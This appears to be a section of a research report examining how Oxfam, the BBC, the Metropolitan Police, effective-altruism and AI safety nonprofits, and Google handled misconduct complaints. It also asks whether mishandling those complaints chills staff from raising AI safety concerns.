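In 2011, Oxfam GB investigated its staff in Haiti for sexual misconduct, bullying and harassment. It dismissed four people, and three others resigned, including the country director. According to Devex, which cites the regulator's report, Oxfam gave the director a "phased and dignified exit" to avoid disrupting its aid program and damaging its reputation, but ended the contracts of more junior staff accused of similar behavior.

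Oxfam told the regulator about the case at the time but left out important details, which The Times published in 2018. The Charity Commission concluded in June 2019 that Oxfam had tolerated poor behavior and failed to heed warnings, including some from its own staff. According to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019), the regulator found no evidence of a cover-up but had the impression that Oxfam's desire to protect its reputation and donor relationships had influenced how it handled the case. Oxfam accepted the findings. Its former leaders replied through a law firm that they had sent investigators immediately and suspended the suspects, but they acknowledged that they had not done enough.

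The INEQE Group, a safeguarding consultancy, examined 245 incidents at Oxfam from 2011 to 2018, surveyed nearly 2,000 people and visited the charity's operations in Rwanda and Tanzania. Many case files were bundles of printed emails, and a significant number of entries in the case register had no paperwork. In the UK, 76 of 129 cases met the criteria for referral to the local official who handles allegations against people working with children, but the reviewers could confirm only one referral. The problem in these cases was that Oxfam failed to pass on what people had reported, not that staff stayed silent.

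Oxfam's case counts don't show how many people kept quiet. Only 14 of the 245 cases concerned abuse of the people Oxfam was helping, which the INEQE Group discusses as part of a long-standing problem of under-reporting in the aid sector. It treats the rise in reports since 2011 as a sign that Oxfam had become better at identifying abuse. Both readings are plausible. Oxfam GB's *Update to Oxfam statement on the Independent Commission report* (2019) provides more direct evidence of silence. Researchers working for a separate independent commission had held confidential focus groups, where some people described things that had apparently not reached the safeguarding team. Oxfam said it would investigate the possible safeguarding cases raised by this testimony.

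The Charity Commission required Oxfam to make 100 improvements and had an outside firm check them. Its *Charity inquiry follow-up* (2021) reports that by September 2020 Oxfam had fully completed 69, made serious efforts on 25 and partly met four. The other two were excluded from the assessment. One of the four partly met requirements was to develop reviews of whether Oxfam's safeguarding work was effective. The scores therefore show that Oxfam changed its training, policies and records, but not whether people had become more willing to report abuse. Oxfam also published studies of why people in Iraq, Myanmar and Ghana were reluctant to report misconduct.

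Oxfam staff have since been willing to complain about their own chief executive, Halima Begum. She left in December 2025 after a review of staff complaints found what Oxfam called "very serious concerns" about her conduct and leadership. In Devex's *Ousted Oxfam CEO lambastes charity for 'brutal' dismissal*, she calls the complaints false and malicious and says she felt forced to resign. She has brought an employment claim. Civil Society's *Commission reveals Oxfam concerns under review as part of compliance case* (2026) reports that she had made a whistleblowing complaint against the chair two months before she left. An employment lawyer hired by Oxfam concluded that the trustees had acted in good faith, according to Civil Society's *Trustees acted ‘in good faith’ over CEO’s departure, Oxfam-commissioned review finds* (2026).

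### Deference at the BBC and the Metropolitan Police

Jimmy Savile was one of Britain's best-known television presenters, and the scale of his sexual abuse became public only after he died in 2011. The BBC asked Janet Smith, a retired judge, to examine its culture during his career. She sought evidence from victims, colleagues who had known or suspected something, and anyone who had raised concerns. BBC News' *Savile and Hall* reports that she identified 72 victims of Savile, eight of whom he had raped, and 21 victims of another presenter, Stuart Hall.

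Smith concluded in 2016 that senior managers had not heard the complaints about Savile because of an "atmosphere of fear", which she said still existed. Staff deferred heavily to managers and to stars, whom the BBC called "the talent". Knowledge of the abuse was also incomplete. According to BBC News' *Jimmy Savile and the BBC*, she found that an editor in Manchester in the 1970s was "probably aware" that Hall was having sex on BBC premises and should have told a superior, but did not know that any of the girls were under age.

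Ponsford (2016), in *Dame Janet Smith*, reports Smith's finding that most complaints about Savile never reached the BBC's leaders. Smith also found that the newspaper stories behind the common belief in a cover-up by those leaders were unreliable. This makes the BBC a poor example of the argument's second premise, that colleagues lose trust after seeing an organization treat a complainant badly, because staff can defer to a star without ever having seen anyone complain about him.

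The BBC accepted Smith's conclusions and promised a review of its whistleblowing procedures (Grierson, 2016). By December 2016, it had also changed its contracts with performers so that breaking the bullying and harassment policy counted as a serious breach that could end their work there, according to IRIS, a European bulletin on media law. In April 2025, the consultancy Change Associates published a workplace review for the BBC. It found no toxic culture overall, but still described a minority of people who behaved badly, including some whom colleagues regarded as untouchable.

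Louise Casey's 2023 review of the Metropolitan Police comes closest to describing a general silence. The force commissioned it after one of its officers kidnapped, raped and murdered Sarah Everard in 2021. Casey used staff surveys, interviews and the force's misconduct records. Since 2013, 1,809 officers and staff had faced more than one misconduct case, and the force had dismissed 13 of them. Some of the allegations may have been unfounded, but colleagues who reported these people would usually have seen them keep their jobs.

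Casey found institutional racism, sexism and homophobia. She also described a force in which people kept their heads down and told senior officers what they wanted to hear, even when those officers asked for candid views. This reluctance to speak openly extended well beyond misconduct. It could have come from seeing complaints fail or from the strict hierarchy of a police force, and Casey's evidence cannot separate the two causes.

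The commissioner, Mark Rowley, accepted her diagnosis but would not use the word "institutional", which he considered ambiguous and political. The police inspectorate ended its enhanced monitoring of the force in January 2025. That October, the BBC broadcast covert footage of officers at Charing Cross police station making racist and misogynistic remarks.

### What recurs, and what AI safety organizations share

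The best-documented pattern is that organizations protect people they value. Oxfam treated a country director more leniently than his juniors, and BBC staff thought the broadcaster's stars were beyond criticism. Save the Children is a weaker example because its chief executive had to apologize and said he lost a bonus, and the charity began disciplinary proceedings against another senior executive within days.

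Fear for their reputations affected both charities, though they had better motives too. At an emergency meeting in August 2015, Save the Children's trustees agreed to do right by the people involved first and deal with the risk to the charity's reputation second. But in February 2018, under heavy press scrutiny, the charity said that two trustees had carried out investigations, when they had only overseen informal settlements. It also repeatedly stressed that the complaints had been informal, which upset the woman who had first complained in 2012, because she had filed a formal grievance in 2015.

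There is less evidence that people used the mission as a reason for silence. The clearest case is Oxfam's wish to avoid disrupting its work in Haiti, where it was supplying water to half a million people. The INEQE Group also met staff who thought safeguarding was not core to an aid charity's purpose. But in *Rough Justice*, Purkis and Kennedy argue there is not "a shred of evidence" that anyone at Oxfam put the charity above the people it served.

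Lewis Silkin attributed the informal handling of women's complaints at Save the Children to human resources, which had not explained the policies properly. In 2018, critics alleged that the charity's chair had influenced the women to keep their complaints informal, but Lewis Silkin found no evidence of this.

AI safety organizations have similar reasons to protect valued staff and their own reputations. Some of their researchers are very hard to replace, and many nonprofits depend on the good opinion of a few funders. The mission may also give staff an unusually strong reason to stay silent. Someone who believes her employer is helping to prevent a catastrophe might decide that reporting harassment by a leading researcher would do more harm than good. But the same belief would give her a reason to report a dangerous model. Commitment to the mission could therefore suppress misconduct claims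 while encouraging staff to raise safety concerns, and an organization with plenty of technical dissent might still be hiding harassment.

AI nonprofits are more likely to handle misconduct claims informally because they are small and new. Save the Children UK, a registered company since 1921, had 1,139 staff in 2018, a human resources department and suitable written policies, and it still got the process wrong. A three-year-old nonprofit with ten employees may have no human resources department, and its board may consist of the founder's friends. The larger AI companies have enough staff to run a proper process, but they have grown very quickly. Lewis Silkin thought rapid growth had contributed to Save the Children's problems because the charity had not restated its identity and purpose as it expanded.

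Technical disputes make an AI company harder to review than the BBC. Nobody at the BBC would have argued that Savile's abuse was acceptable, but competent people often disagree about whether a model is safe to release, and a manager who overrules a safety concern may be right. A reviewer would struggle to tell whether managers had suppressed a warning or had considered it fairly and rejected it.

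AI companies also often pay staff partly in shares or options, which charities and police forces can't do. An engineer with $2 million in shares that she can't yet sell would lose $100,000 if a scandal reduced the company's value by 5 percent. That gives her a financial reason to keep a colleague's misconduct private. The shares also give her a reason to stop a dangerous launch, since a disaster could cost her far more, but only if she thinks a disaster is likely enough to outweigh the immediate cost of a delay.

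### Dissent that continued

None of the four organizations was a clear case of misconduct claims being handled badly while staff dissented freely and effectively about everything else. But some staff at three of them kept objecting.

Between 2015 and 2017, Oxfam's safeguarding team raised concerns about its lack of resources, and leaders promised more but did not deliver. The team's members knew as much as almost anyone about how Oxfam handled abuse cases, and they still spoke up. However, raising such problems was their job, and they may have felt safer doing it than an aid worker in a distant office would. Their objections had little effect until the scandal broke, so the weakness was in Oxfam's response rather than in its staff's willingness to speak.

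In late 2011, the BBC news program *Newsnight* dropped an investigation into Savile, and two of its journalists objected. In October 2012, another BBC program, *Panorama*, broadcast an investigation into that decision and what the BBC had known about Savile. BBC journalists were willing to question management on national television even though other staff had been afraid to report Savile. Journalists are trained to challenge authority, and their editors have some independence from the rest of the BBC. If AI researchers have similar habits and protections, they might also keep raising technical criticism after their organization mishandles a harassment complaint.

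Disappointment can sometimes prompt a person to speak, as it did for the woman who complained at Save the Children in 2012. She told the regulator she was scared to raise her concerns again formally, but did so because she believed the charity had let the problem continue. The Commission thought Lewis Silkin would probably never have made its recommendations without the complaints.

### The limits of inquiry evidence

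Inquiries can be very good at establishing what happened to a particular complaint. The Charity Commission examined more than 15,000 documents from Save the Children and interviewed trustees, staff and whistleblowers. One reason to take reviewers' factual findings seriously is that they also rejected two popular stories, that the charity's chair had pressured complainants and that newspapers had shown a cover-up by the BBC's leaders.

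These reviews are much less reliable as evidence that mishandled complaints cause silence, because people commission them after something has gone badly wrong. A fair test would also need organizations that handled complaints well, and others that handled them badly without a scandal. If staff are afraid to speak at half of all large organizations, finding fear at these four does little to show what caused it.

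The INEQE Group decided not to compare Oxfam with other aid charities because nobody had detailed evidence of how good their safeguarding was. Oxfam may have been better than most. Dyan Mazurana, a researcher at Tufts University, told the reviewers that people in the sector had repeatedly recommended Oxfam to her as an example of good practice. When she contacted other agencies they had named, those agencies asked her not to use them as examples and called their own work "abysmal".

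Reviewers can also see a pattern more clearly once they know how events turned out. In December 2017, two months before the Haiti story broke, the Charity Commission reported some weaknesses at Oxfam but also several examples of best practice, and saw no sign that its staff faced greater risks than those at similar organizations. Eighteen months later, it described a culture that tolerated poor behavior. By then it had much more evidence, which may fully explain the change. But the regulator had also been publicly criticized for not asking more questions in 2011. Purkis and Kennedy argue that this pressure made the inquiry "more of a prosecution" than an impartial search for facts. Purkis is not neutral, however, since he had reviewed Oxfam's governance as a consultant in 2017.

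Memory creates a similar problem. Smith's witnesses described events going back to 1959. A man who says fear kept him quiet about Savile in 1975 may be right, or he may not have cared much at the time and now find fear easier to admit than indifference. Records from the time could help settle this, but people rarely write down concerns they have decided not to raise, and organizations lose or destroy old files.

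The scope of a review also limits what it can find. The barrister who chaired the Oxfam review objected that the INEQE Group had exceeded its terms of reference by judging Oxfam's general safeguarding before 2017, and the lead reviewer disagreed. Save the Children's regulator, by contrast, did not examine the charity's work with children. Future reviewers could learn more about whether the handling of a misconduct case affects other dissent by asking every witness whether they had ever withheld a concern about the organization's work itself, when, and whether they already knew about the case.

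## Complaints at AI safety nonprofits and in their community

Most of the evidence about complaints at AI safety nonprofits comes from people who published their own accounts and from the organizations' replies. Four cases between 2018 and 2026 left a detailed public record, and in each, someone eventually wrote about the problem online or talked to a journalist. This could mean that people in this community speak freely, or that they had no better place to take a complaint.

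### A small, closely connected field

Many of these organizations have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes the movement's close ties to the companies leading the AI boom and mentions accusations of alarmism and cult-like behavior. The movement overlaps with the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better. They meet through websites, workshops and shared houses.

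An AI safety nonprofit may have ten or fifty employees, and a colleague may also be a housemate, a former partner or an adviser on someone's next grant. In *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), a TIME article, seven women connected to effective altruism said they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within the movement. Many asked for anonymity because so few people and organizations control the jobs. The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handles interpersonal problems in the movement, replied that the article misrepresented how the team responds. The team said it had acted on some of the incidents years earlier and had never heard of others.

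In a forum discussion of the article, a woman with seven years in the movement explained why she had never reported anything to that team. Senior researchers she approached for mentoring kept asking her out, mostly politely, and avoided her when she declined. A couple of men controlled her access to office space, events and extra funding, and she thought making a fuss would ruin her career. She did not blame the team, because no single man had clearly broken a rule and she couldn't think of anything the team could do.

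A few funders also have a great deal of influence. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than six times as much as Longview Philanthropy. For 2026, it expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Although that would make funding less concentrated, someone who falls out with one organization may still need a grant from the funder that supports it.

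People in the field tend to believe their work is urgent, and some of the women told Alter that the movement's high-minded goals act as a moral shield. Many people in the field also value saying what they think even when it is awkward, which in principle should make it easier to complain about a colleague or a dangerous decision.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024 to 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a community-building charity that runs conferences and hosts the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It does not train or test AI models, but this report covers a case there because AI safety draws on the same community and both sides have described the case in public.

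On February 27, 2026, Frances Lorenz, who worked on CEA's conference team, published *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026) on the forum. She writes that in November 2024 an unnamed colleague sent a long document to his manager, human resources, the chief executive and two other colleagues. The document included a sexualized account of an assault she had suffered outside work, speculation about her mental health and comments on her private life. Human resources passed it to the new chief operating officer, and the legal team received it too. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees eventually had access to it.

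Lorenz learned of the document only because one recipient told her informally, repeating, "You can't let HR know I told you." Lorenz went to the Community Health team. According to her partner, the team arranged for her and the colleague to work in separate rooms, and CEA then asked the team to stay out of a human resources matter. For nine months after the colleague sent the document, managers took no action over what he had written about her.

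In August 2025, Lorenz made a formal complaint. Her director pressed for an external review, and CEA hired outside lawyers to decide whether the conduct was harassment. CEA's own legal team did the interviews. The team told Lorenz that the colleague said he had been exploring whether to stay at CEA and that the document was about more than her. She asked to see the document before the decision, but CEA did not let her.

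In October, the outside lawyers concluded that the conduct was harassment. CEA ordered the two employees to have no contact but expected them to keep using the same office. It would invite both to the same events, including conferences that Lorenz organized and the other employee could skip. Staff suggested "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times". CEA also promised training for managers and said it was taking other steps that it could not disclose. A large company could have moved one of them to another building, but an organization of 50 people has fewer options. Lorenz found the arrangement intolerable and resigned.

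Lorenz then appealed to the board, which appointed a second outside investigator. He concluded that the conduct was sexual harassment under the UK's Equality Act 2010 and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He saw no evidence that managers had recognized it as sexual harassment and ignored it. Under the Act, conduct can be harassment because of its effect, even if the person meant no harm, as long as it is reasonable for it to have that effect. Lorenz objected that people at CEA had focused on the colleague's intentions and taken his word about them.

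The appeal also revealed gaps in the first review. CEA's legal team said it had considered only harassment, not sexual harassment, because Lorenz had not asked it to consider the latter. It had not investigated the managers who received the document, although CEA's policy required managers to act on suspected harassment or face discipline. It told Lorenz it had wanted to decide quickly for her benefit.

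During the appeal, a board member raised the possibility of a settlement. Lorenz replied that she would sign nothing that stopped her from publishing her story. The chief executive, Zachary Robinson, contacted her on the day the investigator shared his report. By then, CEA had started a process that led to the colleague's resignation, hired an experienced human resources manager and announced a new policy on personal and professional interactions. Robinson also sent a written apology, which Lorenz considered genuine. In return for compensation, she agreed not to bring legal claims, and CEA paid for a lawyer to advise her. It also agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause, which surprised her lawyer. She says CEA never tried to deter her from writing.

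Lorenz does not know why the outcome changed so much. The second report may have shown leaders how serious the matter was. But she had also said she would publish, and a respected man in the movement had contacted Robinson on her behalf. Robinson's public reply did not settle which of these mattered. CEA staff could reasonably conclude that a threat to publish works better than a complaint, even if the report was what changed Robinson's mind.

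A lack of policies doesn't explain the failure. In October 2024, the month before the colleague sent his document, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) listed updated anti-harassment policies and streamlined whistleblowing policies among the reforms at the two charities that housed CEA. Silence doesn't explain it either, because the colleague had sent written evidence of his conduct to the people responsible for acting on it.

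### Protecting the person who complains

Robinson apologized again on the forum and said that CEA had made serious mistakes. He explained that staff had understood the document as a complaint about someone's behavior, which the colleague had brought to human resources. An employer must treat such complaints confidentially, assess them seriously and not retaliate against the person who made them, partly to avoid discouraging other employees from raising concerns. Staff therefore focused on the colleague's concerns and did not investigate what he had written about Lorenz. Robinson called this approach too limited and said that raising a concern does not require disclosing a colleague's sexual assault.

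Lorenz replied that the document was not a confidential complaint, because the colleague had sent it to five people himself. She thought human resources should have told him to stop sharing it and to rewrite it without other people's personal information. CEA could then have treated his complaint and his conduct separately. Another commenter pointed out that CEA's inaction could also discourage staff from reporting harassment. A third thought that employees would easily understand a rule that they may complain about a colleague as long as they don't sexually harass anyone.

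Some commenters disagreed. One thought human resources had been right to show the document to the legal team and the chief operating officer, who would have to assess it. Another, who later deleted several comments, argued that a good employer does not tip off the subject of a complaint or punish its author, and that forum users were judging a document they had not read. But Robinson did not say that the complaint was about Lorenz, and she says nobody at CEA ever raised a problem with her behavior. The two outside reviewers knew far more than the forum users did, and both found harassment.

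Treating the complaint and the conduct separately seems right, but employers should do so cautiously. People who report misconduct are often upset and write too much, and they can rarely describe it without revealing something private about someone. If CEA punished every excess, a victim of harassment might leave out facts that an investigator needs. This document is a fairly easy case because, according to Lorenz's partner, the second investigator could not think of a situation in which writing it would have been appropriate, and the colleague had also sent it beyond the people who handle complaints.

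The same approach would work for safety concerns. Suppose a tester harshly accuses a colleague of faking a result and includes details of his medical history. The company can tell her to remove those details, and discipline her if she keeps sharing them, but it still has to find out whether he faked the result.

### Candor and its limits

CEA told the second investigator that its employees could be unusually transparent with their managers and valued very candid conversation. This norm makes sense because employees who must weigh every word about a colleague will say less, and many safety concerns involve criticism of a particular person, such as a researcher who cut a test short. Lorenz often heard people in the movement say they did not want staff to become afraid to talk to their managers. One commenter objected to condemning all talk of a coworker's private troubles, because a kind person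 might tell a manager that a struggling colleague's dog had just died.

The investigator did not consider candor a mitigating factor. He found it hard to understand why no manager had recognized that the information was too personal and sensitive to share. Lorenz adds that her own team was just as open and that, as far as she knows, nobody on it harassed anyone.

Staff can also be candid about colleagues while staying silent toward leaders. According to Lorenz, none of the 11 people who first received the document reported it, though some of them were not bystanders but the executives and human resources staff who should have acted on such a report. The one recipient who told Lorenz did so in secret and was afraid of getting into trouble. Lorenz also describes senior colleagues who seemed unwilling to disagree with the legal team or the executives on her behalf. If she is right, staff felt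 free to talk to managers about each other but not to tell managers they were wrong, which a safety researcher needs to be able to do when a manager dismisses a warning.

### How CEA's staff responded

Lorenz tried almost every route available to her: the Community Health team, a formal complaint, internal documents addressed to leaders, an appeal and finally the forum. Few employees would persist that long, and she credits friends who spent hours teaching her employment law and helping her draft emails.

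At least one colleague left over the case. Sarah Gokhale writes in *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026), published that October, that she quit CEA because its leaders had handled Lorenz's complaint so badly. She gave a critical exit interview, but says nobody passed it on to the leaders. Her account is rare direct evidence for the argument's second premise, that colleagues notice how an organization treats a complainant and lose trust in it. If she is right about the interview, her account also shows that an organization can lose an employee this way without its leaders receiving her explanation.

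After Lorenz published, several people who said they worked at CEA commented under the post, mostly to express sorrow or admiration. One worked in human resources and another on the Community Health team. A commenter who stressed that they weren't speaking for CEA called parts of Robinson's reply defensive and said a shorter apology would have been better. At least some staff were willing to side publicly with Lorenz, although expressing sympathy after two outside findings of harassment takes less courage than objecting before them.

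Another commenter, who claimed to know of similar and worse incidents elsewhere in effective altruism and AI safety, had the opposite reaction: "I was planning to go to CEA to report this. Not anymore." Nobody has verified the claim, and a single comment can't show how many others felt the same. But it is the clearest example of a chilling effect in any of these cases, because someone decided not to report after learning how CEA had treated another person. The withheld report was about misconduct, though, not a dangerous model.

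### A friend in charge of the complaint

In 2023, Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed CEA, commissioned a law firm to investigate complaints about a trustee of its UK charity and the Community Health team's handling of them. The trustee had resigned that February, soon after the TIME article described him without naming him.

The boards of Effective Ventures found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several were upset by it. They also found that, in at least one case, he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop. The boards banned him from their activities for two years. He accepted that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression, said he deeply regretted his actions and agreed to follow the restrictions, but told the boards that the finding about continued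 contact confused him.

The complaints had reached the Community Health team before the article appeared, but the team member who handled them was a friend of the trustee. She told him that his behavior was inappropriate, and some of the incidents happened after that. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had influenced her, but the team had no procedure for handing a case to someone else and no rule on when to tell the boards, and few people checked her decisions. She told two board members some of what she knew, but in their other roles, one as a member of a research institute and the other as a colleague who later became her manager. The full boards heard about the trustee's conduct only after the article appeared.

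People at a larger organization rarely hold so many overlapping roles. Women did speak up in this case, and the information reached people with the power to act, but nobody treated it as a report to the board. The boards decided against disciplining members of the team because the mistakes were unintentional and not serious enough. The team member apologized and listed what she should have done, such as asking the women whether she could bring in a colleague. The team has since added caseworkers, who check one another's work on important cases.

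The investigators spoke to women whom the team member already knew about, so they could have missed others. Because several interviewees asked to remain anonymous, the boards withheld much of the evidence. The boards advised readers to change their minds less than they would have if they had seen all of it.

### A panel that cleared the accused

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills through workshops, had made some of the same mistakes in 2018. CFAR wrote the following year that a man who had attended its workshops had also worked at several of its events as a volunteer or contractor, and that some staff had become friends with him. In January 2018, a former partner of his took allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. The panel consisted of one CFAR employee and two outside volunteers.

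That April, the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The panel had left the allegations out of its report to protect people's privacy, so the leaders decided without knowing what he was accused of. CFAR later wrote that the report repeated his own story almost word for word and that its leaders should have noticed. In September, three online posts publicly described the allegations. CFAR then judged them credible, called its earlier response "terribly inadequate" and disbanded the panel. CFAR says it knows of no serious harm from his involvement with the organization, though some people told it they had trusted him more because they saw him at its events.

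At CEA, too many people saw a private document about Lorenz. CFAR made the opposite mistake by showing too little to the people making the decision. Its panel could have told the leaders that the allegations concerned abuse and still protected the former partner's privacy.

Some CFAR staff had voiced concerns about the man before the posts. Many had found him manipulative, and they kept him out of some events, but they made these decisions case by case. At a 2017 program for high school students, he persuaded a staff member to ask whether he could invite a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at a festival. Other staff stepped in to prevent it, though the student had already decided not to go. CFAR then stopped inviting him to youth programs but did not ban him from its other events. It has since tried to make it easier for staff to veto an invitation or record a concern,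 which could help it connect separate warnings about the same person.

CFAR ended its account by inviting feedback and naming an outside contact for anyone who preferred not to write to its leaders. The contact was the CEA employee who had handled the complaints about the Effective Ventures trustee. People with a complaint in this community may find that several organizations have the same person as their independent contact.

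### The dispute over Nonlinear

The dispute at Nonlinear, a small organization that supports new AI safety projects, shows what can happen when nobody has the authority to investigate. In September 2023, Ben Pace, who had helped run a shared office for AI safety researchers, published allegations from two unnamed former employees who had lived and traveled with Nonlinear's founders. The employees said they had been poorly paid, had become dependent on the founders and feared retaliation if they spoke. The founders, who had threatened to sue Pace for libel before he published, denied mistreating them. They argued that free travel, food and housing made the pay reasonable, and that Pace had refused to wait a week for evidence that would disprove many of the claims. They released a long rebuttal that December.

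The accusations had already surfaced by March 2023, when a forum user complained that someone had reported concerns about Nonlinear to CEA months before they became public, with little visible effect. The user also noted that one of the founders denied the accusations. Another user replied that several people were investigating, but that no governing body could force Nonlinear to do anything. The Community Health team could keep people out of CEA's events, but it had no power over another organization's pay or management.

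The forum thus took the place of an investigator, a role it was poorly suited to. Pace could not compel anyone to hand over records, and the founders had to answer serious accusations in front of people who might hire or fund them. Readers had to weigh hundreds of claims themselves. A commenter on the Effective Ventures statement later pointed out that some people who vouched for Nonlinear had never lived with the founders while working for them. Their good impressions could be sincere but still be weak evidence of how the founders treated employees.

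The same commenter objected to a popular message in which a colleague vouched for the Effective Ventures trustee's character. She argued that a skilled manipulator would also have impressed his colleagues, though she did not claim that the trustee was one. If manipulators and honest people are equally likely to make a good impression, then a good impression should not change anyone's opinion. Another user replied that someone who knows a person well can still offer useful evidence about why he behaved as he did. Readers' votes cannot settle such a disagreement, and they may favor the better-known writer.

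### Whether open criticism is a sign of health

Public criticism arguably shows that dissent survives in this community. Lorenz criticized CEA by name in a post on a website that CEA runs, and CEA left it up. The post reached a score of 683 in readers' votes. Robinson had already agreed to a settlement that left Lorenz free to publish, and critics of his reply called for resignations in the same thread. Staff at most companies could not expect anything similar. CFAR and the Effective Ventures boards also published unusually frank accounts of their own failures, although one critic faulted CFAR for taking six months to give a full one.

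People went public after other channels had failed them. Lorenz had complained internally for months, CFAR's panel had cleared the accused man, and the Community Health team had known about the trustee before the TIME article. Public posts also overrepresent people who write well, have supportive friends and can afford to lose their jobs. Lorenz says many women in the community have told her in confidence about harassment they never reported to the Community Health team.

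Forum users do not always welcome criticism either. In November 2022, a woman wrote on the forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women. One commenter replied that her post would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning it would make it harder for people to think clearly. Other users heavily downvoted the post, and she later removed it. Lorenz got a much better reception, perhaps partly because she had two outside findings in her favor.

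The two views are compatible, because speaking in public and speaking to managers are different choices. The best test of CEA's internal channels is how its staff acted before Lorenz published her post. One person warned her in secret, her director argued for her, and Gokhale left after an exit interview that apparently led to no action. Many more people spoke after the post appeared, when they could see that others agreed and that CEA had accepted the findings. This suggests that the post made speaking up easier and that CEA's internal channels had been much less open than the forum thread makes them look. Confirming this would require a confidential survey of CEA's staff.

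A forum is also a poor substitute for an internal channel when the concern is about an AI system. Lorenz could publish her story without endangering anyone else, but a researcher who finds that a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon cannot safely post the details, and readers could not judge a warning without them. None of the four cases involves someone withholding a technical safety concern, so they offer little direct evidence on whether mishandling complaints discourages people from raising such concerns.

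Some of the people involved have since become more outspoken. Gokhale, who now works at Coefficient Giving, says she speaks increasingly publicly about the harassment and discrimination she sees in AI safety. She, Lorenz and a third woman are collecting reports of both through confidential calls, without funding and independently of their employers. They plan to ask the large funders to require minimum standards from the organizations they support. The reports can't show how common the problem is, because people whose complaints went well have little reason to call. But the plan makes sense because the field has few funders, so a handful of grant conditions could reach many small nonprofits that have no human resources department. Funders would need to design those conditions carefully, since an organization that could lose its main grant over a complaint would have a stronger reason to hide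 it.

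## Complaints and dissent at AI companies

AI companies offer a better test than the nonprofits of whether the handling of misconduct claims affects other dissent, because some employees who complained about colleagues were also responsible for finding fault with the company's AI. At Google, one executive dealt with both kinds of complaint, and at OpenAI the board did. The published complaints at DeepMind are only about conduct. Several people at these companies have said they were afraid to speak up, but none of the accounts below describes someone keeping quiet about a dangerous system because a misconduct claim was mishandled.

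### Google's walkout

In October 2018, The New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package despite an employee's claim of sexual misconduct, which he denied. A week later, thousands of Google employees walked out to protest how the company handled such cases. One of their demands was an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google dropped it for individual sexual harassment and assault claims that November, and for other employee disputes the next year.

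In April 2019, two of the organizers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, wrote to colleagues that Google had retaliated against them. Stapleton said her manager had told her she would be demoted. Whittaker, who had co-founded a research institute on the social effects of AI, said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating and said it often reassigns staff as its needs change.

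If Whittaker's account is right, Google responded to a protest about misconduct by stopping her work on the harms of AI. That would have removed a critic, whether or not it deterred her colleagues. But she had also campaigned against a military AI contract and an appointment to Google's AI ethics council, so if managers were punishing her, the misconduct protest was not the only possible reason.

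### The Ethical AI team

Around the time of the walkout, members of Google's Ethical AI team were also complaining about misconduct. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led the team, which studied how AI systems can harm people, especially minorities. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* (2021) draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and AI academics. According to four people, Gebru and another researcher told their bosses in late 2018 that people at another institution had accused a Google AI researcher of sexual harassment. Google says it began investigating immediately.

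Gebru and Mitchell then raised the case over lunch with Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research. They also told him that women got lower positions than less-qualified men. Dean disputed this. He said he had not heard the harassment claims and would look into them. About a month later, according to several people, he put the accused man in charge of a major new research project.

Dean dismissed the man in July 2019 for "leadership issues". A month earlier, Google had received allegations about his behavior on its own premises, and it had not finished investigating them. After his dismissal, the man threatened to sue. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's lawyers told the women who had reported him that they might hear from his lawyers, would not commit to defending them, and suggested they hire their own. Google replied that it investigates every allegation and that many of these accounts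 are inaccurate.

The team's disputes about AI came later. In spring 2020, Gebru wanted to examine data from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, to see whether a pedestrian's skin tone or use of a wheelchair affected how well the technology detected them. This was a safety question, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill them. Discussions with lawyers and Waymo delayed the work for months. Waymo said it wanted to ensure that any conclusions were reliable.

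That November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, told Gebru to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru refused and wrote that if Google could not meet certain conditions, she would settle on a last day at the company. Kacholia replied that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned. According to Fortune (2021), she said Google fired her after she raised questions about its treatment of Black employees during the dispute over the paper. Dean defended her removal, writing that the paper left out relevant research and that its authors had not given Google the usual time to review it. Several researchers said Google did not enforce that rule evenly.

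Dean therefore received the harassment complaints and later defended the removal of Gebru, who had made them. This does not show that the complaints led to her removal. About 18 months after the lunch, he helped her get a promotion, which would be odd if he held the complaints against her. Google also gave her a diversity award in 2019.

Gebru also kept speaking up. Before she joined Google, several women there had told her about harassment and how the company had dismissed their attempts to discuss it. She took the job, complained repeatedly on behalf of other women, and then pursued the Waymo study and the paper. Being ignored seems to have shifted her dissent toward publishing. She told Bloomberg that when she could not change things internally, she sometimes published papers so that outside attention would change them.

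Fortune (2020) describes a letter in which Gebru's colleagues on the Ethical AI team asked Google to offer her a more senior job, apologize to her and commit publicly to academic integrity. Dean told staff the next February that he took "some responsibility" for the break in trust, according to The National. But in an internal poll, his approval on diversity and inclusion among the people who worked under him had fallen from 89 to 62 percent in a year. This is a rare before-and-after measure of staff confidence in a leader, and it supports the argument's second premise. It does not separate the effect of the harassment complaints from that of Gebru's exit, though, and Bloomberg does not report that the poll asked whether staff would still raise a safety concern.

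Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that she had been sending herself emails in which she and Gebru discussed their experiences of discrimination. If so, Google fired a critic of its AI for copying material about a conduct complaint.

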